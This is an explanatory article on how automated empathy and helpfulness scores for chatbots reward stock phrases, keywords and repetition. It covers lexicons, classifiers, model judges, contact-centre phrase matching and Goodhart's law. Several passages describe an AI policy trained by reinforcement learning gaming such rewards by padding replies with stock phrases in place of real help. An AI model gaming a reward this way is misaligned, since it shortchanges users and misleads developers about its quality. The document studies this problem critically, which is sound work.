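# How automated empathy and helpfulness scores for chatbots reward keywords and repetition

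## What an automated empathy or helpfulness score measures

An automated empathy or helpfulness score is a program's numerical estimate of how well a piece of text, usually a chatbot's reply, shows understanding of the person it answers or helps them. Researchers use these scores to compare chatbots, and developers use them to check systems and, increasingly, to train new ones. A program can't observe understanding or help directly, so it has to base the score on features of the text that tend to accompany them, such as words of concern, a question about the person's situation, or an item on a checklist.

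Suppose a user writes that her father came home from hospital yesterday, that she has already shouted at him twice about his pills, and that she feels like a terrible daughter. One chatbot replies entirely in stock phrases, ready-made sentences that fit almost any conversation: "I'm so sorry to hear that. I understand how you feel. You are not alone. Do you want to talk about it?" Another responds to the details she gave: "Two arguments on his first day back sounds like you're worn out. Are you frightened of getting the doses wrong?" Some widely used automated scores can rate the stock reply higher.

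### Why there is no answer key

A program can check a mathematics answer against a known solution, or run a piece of code through tests. *RubricHub* (2026), a paper on grading criteria for language models, notes that training methods built on such checks are hard to apply where no correct answer exists. Empathy is one such case, partly because researchers disagree about what the word means. *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems* (Concannon and Tomalin, 2023) compares two influential definitions. The psychologist Daniel Batson describes empathic concern as a range of feelings that includes compassion, tenderness and grief, while Mohammadreza Hojat, writing about doctors and patients, treats empathy as mainly a matter of understanding. Many technical papers leave the term undefined. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala,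 Welch and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, found such papers, as well as others that used "empathy" and "sympathy" interchangeably.

Helpfulness is no easier to measure, because rating schemes can treat advice in opposite ways. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, applied four rating schemes to 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. One scheme measures how much practical support a reply gives and lists advice as an example. Another measures how much unsolicited advice it gives and includes that among the things a good listener avoids. The same sentence of advice could therefore raise a reply's score on one scheme and lower it on the other.

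Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, argue that evaluators should write out an explicit definition before they measure anything. This is slow, and they describe the temptation to define a concept by whatever is easy to measure instead. They recast a published definition of digital empathy in their own structured format and asked an expert on human–AI relationships to grade it. The expert gave it 2 out of 5 for clarity and 1 out of 5 for how finely it distinguished cases. These are one expert's ratings of a converted text, but they suggest that even published definitions leave much to the scorer's judgment.

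Developers still want an automated score, for understandable reasons. Kumar and colleagues needed 3,150 expert annotations to cover their 200 conversations, and no live service can pay experts to annotate every chat. They also cite cases in which companion chatbots encouraged delusional thinking or suicide, and call for evaluation both before and during deployment. Training also requires a score for every reply the model tries out. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained models this way, combining an empathy score with terms for length and response quality.

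### Three parts of expressed empathy

Much of this research relies on EPITOME, a framework introduced in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020). EPITOME divides expressed empathy into three mechanisms. An annotator scores each mechanism 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong, so a reply can earn up to 6 points. The examples below all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

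| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: expressing warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: communicating an understanding of the person's feelings or experience | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: asking about feelings or experiences the person has not stated | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

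The scale does not measure helpfulness, because a reply that only gives advice ("Try talking to friends") or only states facts gets no points, however useful it may be.

A person using this scale would give the stock reply to the daughter about 3 points: 2 for "I'm so sorry", 1 for "I understand how you feel", and none for the offer to talk, which is too general. The specific reply would get about 4, all for naming her exhaustion and asking about a particular fear. An automated version of the scale could reverse that order. Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on their annotators' labels and found that it sometimes labeled "You are not alone" a strong interpretation and made errors about explorations on offers such as "Do you want to talk?" If a classifier similarly overrated "I understand how you feel" and counted the offer to talk as an exploration, it would give the stock reply at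 least 5. For comparison, the average reply on TalkLife, the online peer-support network they studied, scored 1.09.

People also find some of these mechanisms much easier to label than others. Kumar and colleagues had experts apply EPITOME and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The median was 0.76 for explorations and only 0.29 for interpretations. They attribute the gap to the fact that a question is a clear linguistic marker, whereas judging whether a reply communicates understanding requires guessing what the writer meant. Sharma and colleagues had reported higher agreement, about 0.69 overall, but their annotators had received phone training and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts, and had probably learned a shared convention. This is awkward for anyone building a score, because people label surface features most consistently,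 while experts disagree about the mechanism closest to what most people mean by empathy.

Expressed empathy is a property of a text and does not show what the writer feels. Concannon and Tomalin distinguish a speaker's inherent empathy from the empathy an observer perceives, and argue that only perceived empathy can be measured in chatbots. The distinction matters when scales designed for people are applied to chatbots. EPITOME, for example, counts "I also have anxiety attacks at times" as a strong interpretation. The statement may be true and comforting when it comes from a fellow sufferer, but from a chatbot it is what Concannon and Tomalin call a credibility fallacy, a claim to an experience the system cannot have had. They expect such claims to reduce the empathy that users perceive.

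Whether the user benefits is a separate question. Sharma and colleagues scored expressed empathy partly because asking people in distress to rate replies carries ethical risks. They cite psychotherapy research that links expressed empathy strongly with good outcomes, but that research concerns human therapists. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested three exercise-coaching chatbots that ran on the same underlying model but expressed different amounts of empathy. Over six weeks, the 13 participants struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the non-empathetic one as more engaging and useful. Yet average step counts rose more with the empathetic versions. Thirteen participants are too few to establish whether empathy caused the extra steps, but the study shows that expressed empathy, user ratings and outcomes do not always match.

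The makers of Microsoft's social chatbot XiaoIce measured its empathy even less directly, by the number of turns in a conversation and the number of active users. Concannon and Tomalin object that heavy use doesn't show empathy, since a person may also play a computer game all day.

### Kinds of score

The programs differ mainly in what they take as input.

A lexicon score uses an empathy lexicon, a list of words weighted by how much empathy each one signals. A program looks up every word in the reply and averages the weights. *ER-EDF* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue, uses an index of this type that compares words of concern for others with words of personal distress. The index doesn't take the user's message into account.

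A similarity score measures how closely a chatbot's reply matches a reference reply that a person wrote for the same conversation. The scoring program counts the words the two replies share or compares numerical representations of their meaning. This penalises good replies that differ from the reference. In *EmPO*, Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024) left out word-overlap measures after high-quality replies from GPT-4 and Claude scored low on them in preliminary tests.

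An empathy classifier is a model trained on human labels. The EPITOME classifier takes the user's post and the reply and rates each mechanism of empathy from 0 to 2. It relies on the post less than one might expect, since accuracy on the TalkLife data fell by less than 1.5 percentage points for every mechanism when Sharma and colleagues removed the post from the input, although a measure that gives rarer levels equal weight fell by up to four points. The classifier may also have learned little about stock phrases, because only 293 of the 10,143 labelled pairs were marked as weak interpretations, the level given to "I understand how you feel", while 2,672 were marked as strong.

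A model judge is a language model that receives the conversation and written instructions and returns a grade, often with a sentence of justification. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) includes a judge prompt with a ten-point empathy scale on which polite acknowledgment alone does not earn a 7. A separate prompt has the judge check whether the reply is grounded in the details the user gave. *EMPA* (2026), which scores whole conversations, also calibrates its judge not to reward performative empathy. A judge that followed such instructions should give the specific reply to the daughter a higher score.

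*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. A judge marks the reply on each criterion, and a program combines the marks, usually with weights, into one number. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the criteria fall under cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, and the weights depend on what the person seems to need at that point in the conversation.

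### Describing a system and steering it

All of these scores are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for a target quality such as how well a reply understands and helps the user. Many of them depend on surface features, such as whether a phrase appears, how often it is repeated, and how long the reply is. These features can change without the reply becoming any more or less understanding or helpful. Shi and colleagues criticize existing empathy evaluators for often relying on "shallow warmth proxies".

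A shallow proxy can still be informative when nobody is trying to raise it. Someone on a support forum who writes "This must be terrifying" has probably read the post with some care. The classifier built by Sharma and colleagues picked up at least something that people responded to. Across 235,000 TalkLife interactions, replies with strong expressions of empathy drew 45% more likes from the people seeking support than replies with none. Strong explorations drew 44% fewer likes but 47% more replies, so the result depends on which outcome is measured.

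An empathy score becomes a target once someone uses it to decide what the system will say. A developer does this by trying twenty prompts and keeping the one that scores best. Three volunteers similarly used feedback from Sharma and colleagues' classifier to rewrite supportive replies, raising the average score from 0.8 to 3.0 out of 6. One reply that had only offered a tip about meditation now expressed shared struggle and pain at the news before giving the tip. The new message may well be kinder, but the trial measured only the score, not whether anyone felt better.

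In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes many thousands of replies. A program automatically gives each reply a number, the reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded kinds of reply more likely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a version in which a model judge assesses each criterion in a rubric and the results are combined into a single reward. The policy learns about the user's needs only what the reward reflects. If "I understand how you feel" always earns a point, training will favour the phrase in every conversation. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) notes that an answer can satisfy every item of a rubric and still fail at the task, and that when the rubric is the reward, "that is the answer a policy is trained toward". Goodhart's law, known from economics, is a broader form of this observation: a measure loses its value once it becomes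 a target.

### A survey of 21 systems

Researchers had complained for some years that empathetic chatbots gave trite answers before anyone checked systematically. *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 21 of these chatbots. Most were specialised systems that predate general chat assistants, so the findings are out of date for current products, but the paper's criticism of the scoring is less dated.

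People had evaluated 19 of the 21 systems. Typically, crowdworkers rated single replies for empathy, fluency and relevance, or picked the better of two replies. Fluency and relevance apply to any conversation, so only one number measured empathy, and another team could not reproduce it because it depended on the particular crowdworkers. Lee and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that answers every sad message with "I'm sorry to hear that" and every cheerful one with "I'm happy to hear that". Raters who each see only one exchange would find the program empathetic, fluent and relevant, and would not notice the repetition.

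They then ran nine of the systems on 5,255 turns from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of crowdsourced conversations about emotional situations, and measured four things separately.

*Specificity* rests on how rare the reply's words are. If a word *w* appears in *c* of *R* samples, its inverse document frequency is

IDF(*w*) = log(*R* / *c*).

In a set of 1,000 replies, a word found in 500 of them has an inverse document frequency (IDF) of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a word found in only one has an IDF of 6.91. The program rescales these values so that the most common word gets 0 and the rarest gets 1, then averages them over the reply. All nine systems scored below the human writers.

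*Reflection* is how much a reply takes up what the person has said, as estimated by a model built to give feedback to trainee counsellors. All but one system scored lower than the human writers, whose own scores were not high. *Word choice* compares the emotional strength of the reply's words with that of the user's, and a small difference counts as good. On this measure, some systems from 2019 and 2020 often did better than later ones.

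*Diversity* gave the clearest result. The human writers produced 5,201 different replies to the 5,255 prompts. The system CEM produced only 795, so it used each reply about 6.6 times on average, and KEMP produced 925. MIME, which is older than both, produced 4,719. The usual ratings of single replies could not have revealed this repetition.

Lee and colleagues say their measures were good enough to uncover problems in existing systems, but that it would take a human study to show they were fit to serve as a benchmark. Sotolar and colleagues adopted most of the four measures but could not reproduce the reflection model that one of them needs. These measures are also proxies. The specificity formula does not take into account whether a rare word relates to the user's message, so "doses" would raise the score of a reply about a sick cat as readily as that of a reply to the daughter. Diversity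 has a similar gap. A system called EmoCause opened its replies with 759 different words, nearly twice the 407 that the human writers used, but that does not mean it was nearly twice as attentive.

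## Scores that count empathic words

A lexicon score is the easiest empathy score to analyze, because the program only looks up words and adds numbers. Anyone with the list can calculate by hand how much a different wording would change the score.

### How researchers rate words for empathy

Writing such a list by hand is difficult. Batson's emotion scale asks people how compassionate, tender or warm they feel. Sedoc, Buechel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Word Ratings for Empathy and Distress from Document-Level User Responses*, decided against using its words because people rarely use some of them ("perturbed") and often use others in unrelated senses, as in warm soup or a tender steak. The researchers instead derived the first empathy lexicon from ratings of whole messages.

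The messages came from an existing dataset. People had read news stories, written informal messages in response, and rated their own empathy (concern for someone else) and distress (their own discomfort) from 1 to 7. The dataset had these two ratings for each message but none for individual words.

The simplest way to get from messages to words is to average. If "hospital" appears in three messages whose writers rated their empathy 5, 6 and 7, the word gets a 6. Sedoc and colleagues did better with a small neural network that works on word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, computed from a very large body of text, that places words with similar uses close together. For a message of *n* words, the program averages the vectors,

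*d* = (vec(*w*₁) + … + vec(*w*ₙ)) / *n*,

and trains the network *f* until *f*(*d*) comes close to the writer's own rating. It then feeds in the vector of a single word instead of an average, and takes *f*(vec(*w*)) as the rating of that word.

No human empathy ratings existed for single words, so the researchers could not check the results directly and first tested the method on other emotional qualities. When the network rated how positive or negative words are, its ratings correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings, against 0.39 for simple averaging. The researchers then applied the empathy lexicon to 2,405 Facebook users who had filled in an empathy questionnaire, averaging the ratings of all the words in each person's posts. These averages correlated at 0.18 with the questionnaire scores, twice the correlation from simple averaging, but this accounts for only about 3% of the differences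 in those scores. The users had written about 760 posts each, and a single chatbot reply contains far fewer words to average.

The finished lexicon has 9,356 entries, and much of it makes sense. "Grieving", "heartbroken" and "condolences" are in a high-empathy group, and "idiot" and "moron" are in low-empathy ones. Other entries reflect the content of the news stories. Among the highest-rated words are "lukemia", a misspelling, at 6.90 and "lakota", the name of a Native American people, at 6.70. Detroit and Chicago are also in a high-empathy group. Roughly 6% of the entries are names, dates, numbers or punctuation. "Worrying" gets 1.10, the same as "joke" and "wacky". "Anything" and "else" are in a low-empathy group, so a chatbot that asks "Is there anything else on your mind?" is using two low-empathy words.

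These ratings are a reasonable measure of which words people use when they feel for someone in a news story. Chatbot replies differ because they address the person who is suffering, so scoring them with this lexicon assumes that the ratings also apply to them.

### Totals and averages

Once a list exists, a program can score a reply in two obvious ways. It can add up the weights of the listed words, counting every other word as zero:

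total = weight(*w*₁) + weight(*w*₂) + … + weight(*w*ₙ)

Or it can divide that sum by the number of words in the reply:

average = total / *n*

A toy list shows how the two behave. Suppose it contains only "sorry", "understand", "feel" and "frightened", each with a weight of 1. Reply A is the specific reply to the daughter, "Two arguments on his first day back sounds like you're worn out. Are you frightened of getting the doses wrong?" It has 20 words and one match. Reply B, the stock phrase "I understand how you feel", has five words and two matches.

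| Reply | Words | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| B four times | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| A, then B | 25 | 3 | 0.12 |
| A, then B four times | 40 | 9 | 0.225 |

With the total score, each repetition of B adds 2 points, without limit. The average score removes that incentive, because repeating B multiplies the matches and the words by the same factor. However, B's average score is still eight times A's.

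It also leaves a reason to repeat B after a better reply. If a reply has *m* points in *n* words, and someone appends *k* copies of a phrase worth *p* points in *q* words, the new average is

(*m* + *kp*) / (*n* + *kq*).

This ratio rises with every copy as long as the phrase has a higher share of listed words than the original reply, and it approaches *p*/*q*, which is 0.40 here. Twenty copies of B after A would give 0.34. Dividing by length therefore stops a reply made up only of stock phrases from gaining by repetition, but a reply with some substance still gains.

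Removing useful words can also raise the average. Shortening A to "Are you frightened?" raises its score from 0.05 to 0.33, and the single word "Sorry" scores 1, the maximum. Nineteen of the twenty words in A lower its score, including those about the arguments and the doses, which are the evidence that the reply drew on what the daughter wrote.

*ER-EDF*, whose index uses the lexicon from Sedoc and colleagues, sensibly divides by all the words in a reply, not just the listed ones, so that a reply with one empathic word doesn't score as high as one that is empathic throughout. On the toy list, dividing by matches alone would give every reply with at least one match a perfect 1. But by this measure, "empathic throughout" only means having a high proportion of listed words, which is easiest to achieve with short stock phrases. *ER-EDF* also adds penalties for repetition, length and poor fit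 with the conversation.

### What a word list leaves out

Both formulas treat a reply as a bag of words. Order and grammar drop out.

Negation is the simplest case. "I don't understand how you feel" still has two matches in six words, so its average is 0.33, more than six times that of reply A. A programmer can patch this with a rule that reverses the weight of a word after "not" or "don't". Sarcasm is harder to handle because it uses the same words as a sincere sentence. "I'm sorry you feel that two whole pills are too much" would hurt the daughter, but it scores 0.18.

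Then there is the question of whose feelings the words describe. "I feel sorry for your father" gets 0.33, though the daughter would hear it as an accusation. The problem also affects the index in *ER-EDF*, which is an average of differences:

index = (1/*n*) × the sum over all words of [*e*(*w*) − *d*(*w*)]

Here *e* is a word's empathy weight and *d* its distress weight, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the original scales run from 1 to 7, "healing" has an empathy weight of 0.93 and a distress weight of 0.65, so it adds 0.28 to the sum. "Worrying" has weights of 0.02 and 0.49, so it subtracts 0.47. Yet a chatbot that tells someone "That sounds worrying" is naming the user's distress, not expressing its own. "Terrifying" is in one of the lexicon's high-distress groups, so its distress weight counts against any reply that contains it, even though EPITOME would count "This must be terrifying"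 as a strong interpretation.

*ER-EDF* introduced two other measures alongside the index. The one that agreed best with human preferences compares the emotional words in a reply with those in a reference text, so the score at least depends on the particular conversation.

A list also misses empathy expressed in words that aren't on it. Without the word "frightened", reply A would score zero, although "Two arguments on his first day back" would still show close attention. The score doesn't change with the situation either. "I understand how you feel" gets 0.40 whether it answers the daughter or someone asking when the pharmacy opens.

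Raamkumar and Loh (2024), in *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems*, proposed evaluating chatbots in five ways, one of which was a lexicon of words and phrases for behaviours such as consolation and perspective-taking. Candidate entries would come from high-quality replies in existing datasets, and each entry would have a weight. They argued that a lexicon avoids the biases of human raters and model judges, but warned that "imposters could game the lexicon by merely placing empathetic words in the response". A scoring program should therefore check that the reply is relevant to the conversation before it calculates anything. They left building the lexicon to future work, so there are no results to judge it by.

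The claim about bias seems too strong. Someone still has to choose the high-quality replies and set the weights, and the news-story lexicon shows how much the source texts can matter. The relevance check is a good idea and should stop a program from earning points by mentioning leukaemia to the daughter, but it would probably still accept "I understand how you feel", because stock phrases are relevant to almost anyone in distress. The lexicon would probably also include such phrases, since many supportive replies share them.

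### Phrase matching in customer service

Companies already score people on the phrases they use. The phrases are older than the scoring software. Lewis (2016), in *Dear Customer Service Centers, Please Stop It With the Scripted Empathy*, complained about them on behalf of callers who wanted a problem such as a cable outage fixed quickly. Supervisors at that time listened to a sample of calls, whereas software can now check the transcript of every call.

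Genesys, a company that sells contact-centre software, publishes detailed instructions for this kind of scoring. A manager writes questions, and a language model answers them from the transcript of a call between a customer and an agent (a human employee), with no information about tone. In *AI scoring best practices*, Genesys advises managers to avoid asking "Was the agent empathetic?" and to ask instead whether the agent acknowledged the customer's issue with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I understand". According to Genesys' *How can I measure empathy without using subjective language?*, the AI marks Yes when the transcript includes phrases like these or "That must be frustrating".

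The company scores a set phrase because reviewers can easily agree on whether an agent used it, as they can with a question in EPITOME, and employees can see what the rule requires. In the sample form, a customer says "I've been overcharged" and the agent passes with "I'm sorry to hear that. Let's review your bill together." But because the form scores the phrase, an agent could earn the same Yes with the first sentence alone.

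The form limits how much an agent can gain from empathic words. A yes/no item counts only once, so apologising five times scores no higher than apologising once. Acknowledgment is also only one of ten questions, and another requires a specific step such as a refund or a replacement, for which general apologies don't count. The guide also recommends allowing for different wordings, so a model might well pass an agent who said "That charge is our mistake, and it came at a bad time for you."

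Genesys' *Automated scoring options in evaluation forms* also describes a stricter option, in which a manager defines a "topic", a collection of phrases, and attaches it to an answer. If the software finds the topic in the conversation, it fills in that answer automatically. An unusual but thoughtful acknowledgment is more likely to fail under this option, because the manager must have anticipated something like it. Genesys measures the accuracy of the model-based option by how often human reviewers change the model's answers. This shows whether the model and the reviewers apply the rule in the same way, but not whether customers felt understood.

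Genesys also offers a separate empathy score that runs from −100 to +100. The software classifies each of the agent's phrases as empathetic, neutral or unhelpful, and Genesys' *Understand agent empathy analysis* gives the formula. With *E* empathetic and *U* unhelpful phrases,

score = 100 × (*E* − *U*) / (*E* + *U*).

The company's example has two empathetic and three unhelpful phrases, for a score of −20. Neutral phrases don't enter the formula, so a long explanation of how to fix a router doesn't lower the agent's score. This is an improvement on the average weight per word, but repetition still raises the score. If the agent in the example adds five more empathetic phrases, and the software counts each one, the score rises to +40 even though the three unhelpful phrases remain. An agent with no unhelpful phrases gets 100 for a single "I appreciate your patience".

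The sample empathetic phrases include "Sorry that we couldn't help you. We will serve you better the next time", although it comes at the end of a call that failed. "There is nothing we can do" is on the list of unhelpful phrases. Both may describe the same outcome. The first is more pleasant to hear, but it doesn't bring the customer any closer to a solution.

Some users of the software have tried to make the empathy item more discriminating. In a post on the company's forum, *Quality* (2026), a customer describes a question with three possible answers: empathy was needed and the agent provided it, empathy was needed and the agent didn't provide it, or empathy wasn't needed. Unlike a plain phrase match, this takes account of what the customer said, so an agent wouldn't earn credit for sympathizing with someone who only wants to update an address. But when empathy is needed, the question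 doesn't distinguish a stock phrase from a specific one.

Other companies count phrases too. NICE's *Monitor Agent Phrases* explains how to set up a dashboard that tracks agents' use of phrases in a category such as "Improper Greeting". Burger King is testing headsets in 500 American restaurants that can detect when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you". *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that the company calls these words one of many signals and denies scoring individuals or enforcing scripts. Burger King is also working on capturing tone of voice, according to The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners*.

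*Evaluating Empathy and Resolution in Recorded Customer Calls*, from the vendor Insight7, warns that content scores alone miss language that is "technically correct but emotionally misaligned". It also suggests checking whether the scores predict which agents will get the best customer satisfaction ratings before those ratings arrive. A phrase count that failed this check would be measuring whether agents follow a script.

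### How agents respond to being scored

The telecoms company Cox Communications and the outsourcing firm Teleperformance use AI measurements of agents' empathy in performance reviews, according to USC Annenberg. Most evidence on how agents react to being scored is about automated call scoring in general, which includes phrase matching.

For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in Britain and interviewed union representatives at eight sites. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices constantly recorded, typically with software that judges the call's sentiment. Representatives said that sentiment-related measures could affect variable pay by up to 40%. Some workers saw their scores drop without explanation. Managers and suppliers usually assured representatives that the software analysed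 only the technical content of a call, but many representatives suspected that tone or accent counted too. Feelings were less negative where a manager could correct the software's mistakes.

Secret criteria are harder to game because agents can't recite a list they don't know. Such criteria are also useless for coaching, one of the purposes these systems are sold for. Genesys instead publishes sample phrases, so anyone can see what passes. I expect agents under that system to learn the phrases quickly, but the British interviews are about stress and fairness and don't show whether they do.

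Bot Mutiny's *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff* (2026) recounts a *Guardian* report on a more detailed scheme. Co-op Legal Services uses an OpenAI model to assess more than 50 aspects of each call, with a pass or fail that managers can see. Many of the callers are recently bereaved. One worker said the system monitored "absolutely every word that you say" and called it dystopian. The Co-op describes the AI as a support tool that makes no decisions.

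*AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment at an American software company. Agents who chose to consult frequent AI feedback improved on a performance measure, but adding a comparison with colleagues reduced the gain. The agents who looked at the feedback may have been more motivated to begin with, and improving on the measure doesn't necessarily mean they showed more empathy on calls. Still, the result suggests that how a company uses a score matters, as well as what the score counts.

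### What essay scoring had already shown

Testing companies encountered problems with keyword counting and repetition well before chatbot developers did. EdSurge's *Computerized Grading Has Much To Prove* (2014) reported that Les Perelman, a researcher at MIT, built BABEL, a program that generates meaningless essays, and found that long sentences and big words were enough to earn top marks from a computer.

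One striking nonsense essay doesn't tell a testing company how vulnerable its system is on average. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, argued that developers had to investigate and manage this vulnerability as states gave automated marks more weight. They treated repeated text and inserted keywords as strategies whose effect on marks a developer could measure. A related patent by Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines*, sets out the procedure. A program scores a set of genuine answers, alters every answer in the same way, and scores them again. The alteration might repeat the whole answer, insert words from the question or from a prepared list, or replace ordinary words with longer or rarer synonyms. None of these changes improves the content. The susceptibility of the scoring system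 to an alteration *t* is the average change in score:

*G* = the mean of [score(*t*(*r*)) − score(*r*)] over all answers *r*

The same calculation works for the toy list, with replies A and B as the whole sample. Repeating each reply so that it appears four times gives *G* = 4.5 for the total and 0 for the average weight per word. Appending one "I understand how you feel" to each gives 2 for the total and 0.035 for the average. Although 0.035 looks small, A more than doubles its average, while B gains nothing. A developer who tested only for repetition would have concluded that the average was safe.

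The patent also describes adjusting the scoring system and lowering the mark of any live answer that uses a known strategy. Researchers have since extended the tests to computer-generated gibberish. Some testing companies have kept people involved in scoring. Pearson's *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, for example, describes combining automated scoring with expert judgement in its English test.

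Templates resemble stock phrases more closely than gibberish does. Students can find ready-made essays online that leave a blank for the topic and fill the rest with sentences about the many arguments in favour and the benefits that are too great to ignore. Once the student fills in the blank, the essay is grammatical and roughly on topic. A marker who reads only one may find it dull but acceptable, and will notice the pattern only when many students submit the same essay with different topics.

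## Why pressure on a score separates it from the quality

A marker can infer little from a template sentence once many students copy it. Economists ran into the same difficulty with measures of money.

### A throwaway line about monetary targets

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure money, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, he remarked that any pattern economists observe in the data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it half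 as a joke and had only limited evidence for it.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities that drew on earlier work by Keith Hoskin. This version applies well beyond monetary policy, but it doesn't explain why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which Garrabrant first set out in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

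| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with an empathy score |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also means choosing large errors | The winning draft has more caring words than the others, and is only slightly better |
| Extremal | High scores lie outside the range in which the score tracked the quality | One acknowledgment helps, so the score gives top marks to nine |
| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that bypasses the quality | A developer instructs the chatbot to open with "I understand how you feel" |
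| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the score | A vendor who wants a contract adds the phrases on the buyer's checklist |

The four often occur together.

### Why caring phrases predict empathy in ordinary text

On a peer-support forum, nobody is rewarded for typing "This must be terrifying". The attention that leads someone to write it also makes them more likely to ask a useful question or make a fitting suggestion. Many replies contain nothing like the phrase, so its presence helps identify the better ones.

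Suppose, as an invented example, that attentive writers produce half of all replies and use a caring phrase in 40% of them, while inattentive writers use one in 10% of theirs. Among 100 replies, 20 attentive ones and 5 inattentive ones contain the phrase, so a reply with the phrase has an 80% chance of being attentive. If a manager then requires the phrase in every reply, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for a reply picked at random, so the phrase no longer helps distinguish attentive writers from inattentive ones. The average score rises from 0.25 phrases per reply to 1, though the writers are just as attentive as before.

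This is causal Goodhart. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow. The post also points out that the problem goes away when one only selects from what already exists. A developer who picks the highest-scoring reply from a forum's archive still relies on the natural link between phrases and attention. Instructing a chatbot to use the phrases breaks that link, so selecting is safer, though it has other problems.

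### Picking the best-scoring draft

Suppose a chatbot writes several drafts and a program keeps the one with the highest score, where

score = quality + phrase use.

Quality and phrase use are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0. Quality has a variance of 1 and phrase use a variance of 4, so drafts vary more in phrase use than in quality. The score has a variance of 5 and a correlation of 0.45 with quality, which many researchers would consider respectable for a measure of empathy.

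The formula for the expected quality of a draft with a known score appears in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With averages of zero it is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(phrase use)] = score × 1/5.

The best-scoring of twenty drafts scores about 4.18 points above average. Quality accounts for 0.84 of those points and phrase use for 3.34. A reader who could judge quality directly would have picked a draft whose quality was 1.87 points above average. With 1,000 drafts, the winner's score rises to 7.25 points above average and its quality to 1.45. Choosing from more drafts still improves the reply, but phrase use accounts for four fifths of every gain in score.

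This is regressional Goodhart, which *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the most benign of its four types and the hardest to avoid. The highest-scoring draft is still the best one to pick if the score is all the developer has. Reporting a gain of 4.18 in empathy would be a mistake, but anyone who knew the two variances could correct the figure by dividing it by five.

This reassuring result depends on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum of a goal and an error, and finds only a very weak effect when the error is normal. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the opposite case, where the goal has the heavier tail, as "benign Goodhart",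 because optimization stays useful. With empathy scores, the error seems more likely to have the heavier tail, because a program can repeat a phrase a hundred times, but even the best reply isn't that many times more understanding than a good one.

A rare bad reply can also separate the score from the quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The first two each appear 49% of the time, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 and rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. The third, which could be a reply made entirely of stock phrases, appears 2% of the time and has a quality of only 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its reward to 0.64. Reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88 across ordinary outputs, so a routine validation would find little wrong. But if a program keeps the output with the highest reward, average quality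 rises from 0.74 with one draft to 0.84 with five, then falls to 0.73 with twenty and 0.47 with a hundred. The average reward rises throughout, because a larger batch is more likely to contain the bad reply.

### When a phrase takes the place of help

So far a stock phrase has cost nothing. In a reply of fixed length, though, each one takes the place of something else.

Suppose a reply has five sentences, and the score gives 1 point for each sentence of specific help and 2 for each stock phrase of acknowledgment. To the user, each sentence of specific help is worth 1. The first acknowledgment is worth 1.5, because people like to be acknowledged, and any more are worth nothing.

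| Stock phrases | Specific sentences | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1.5 |

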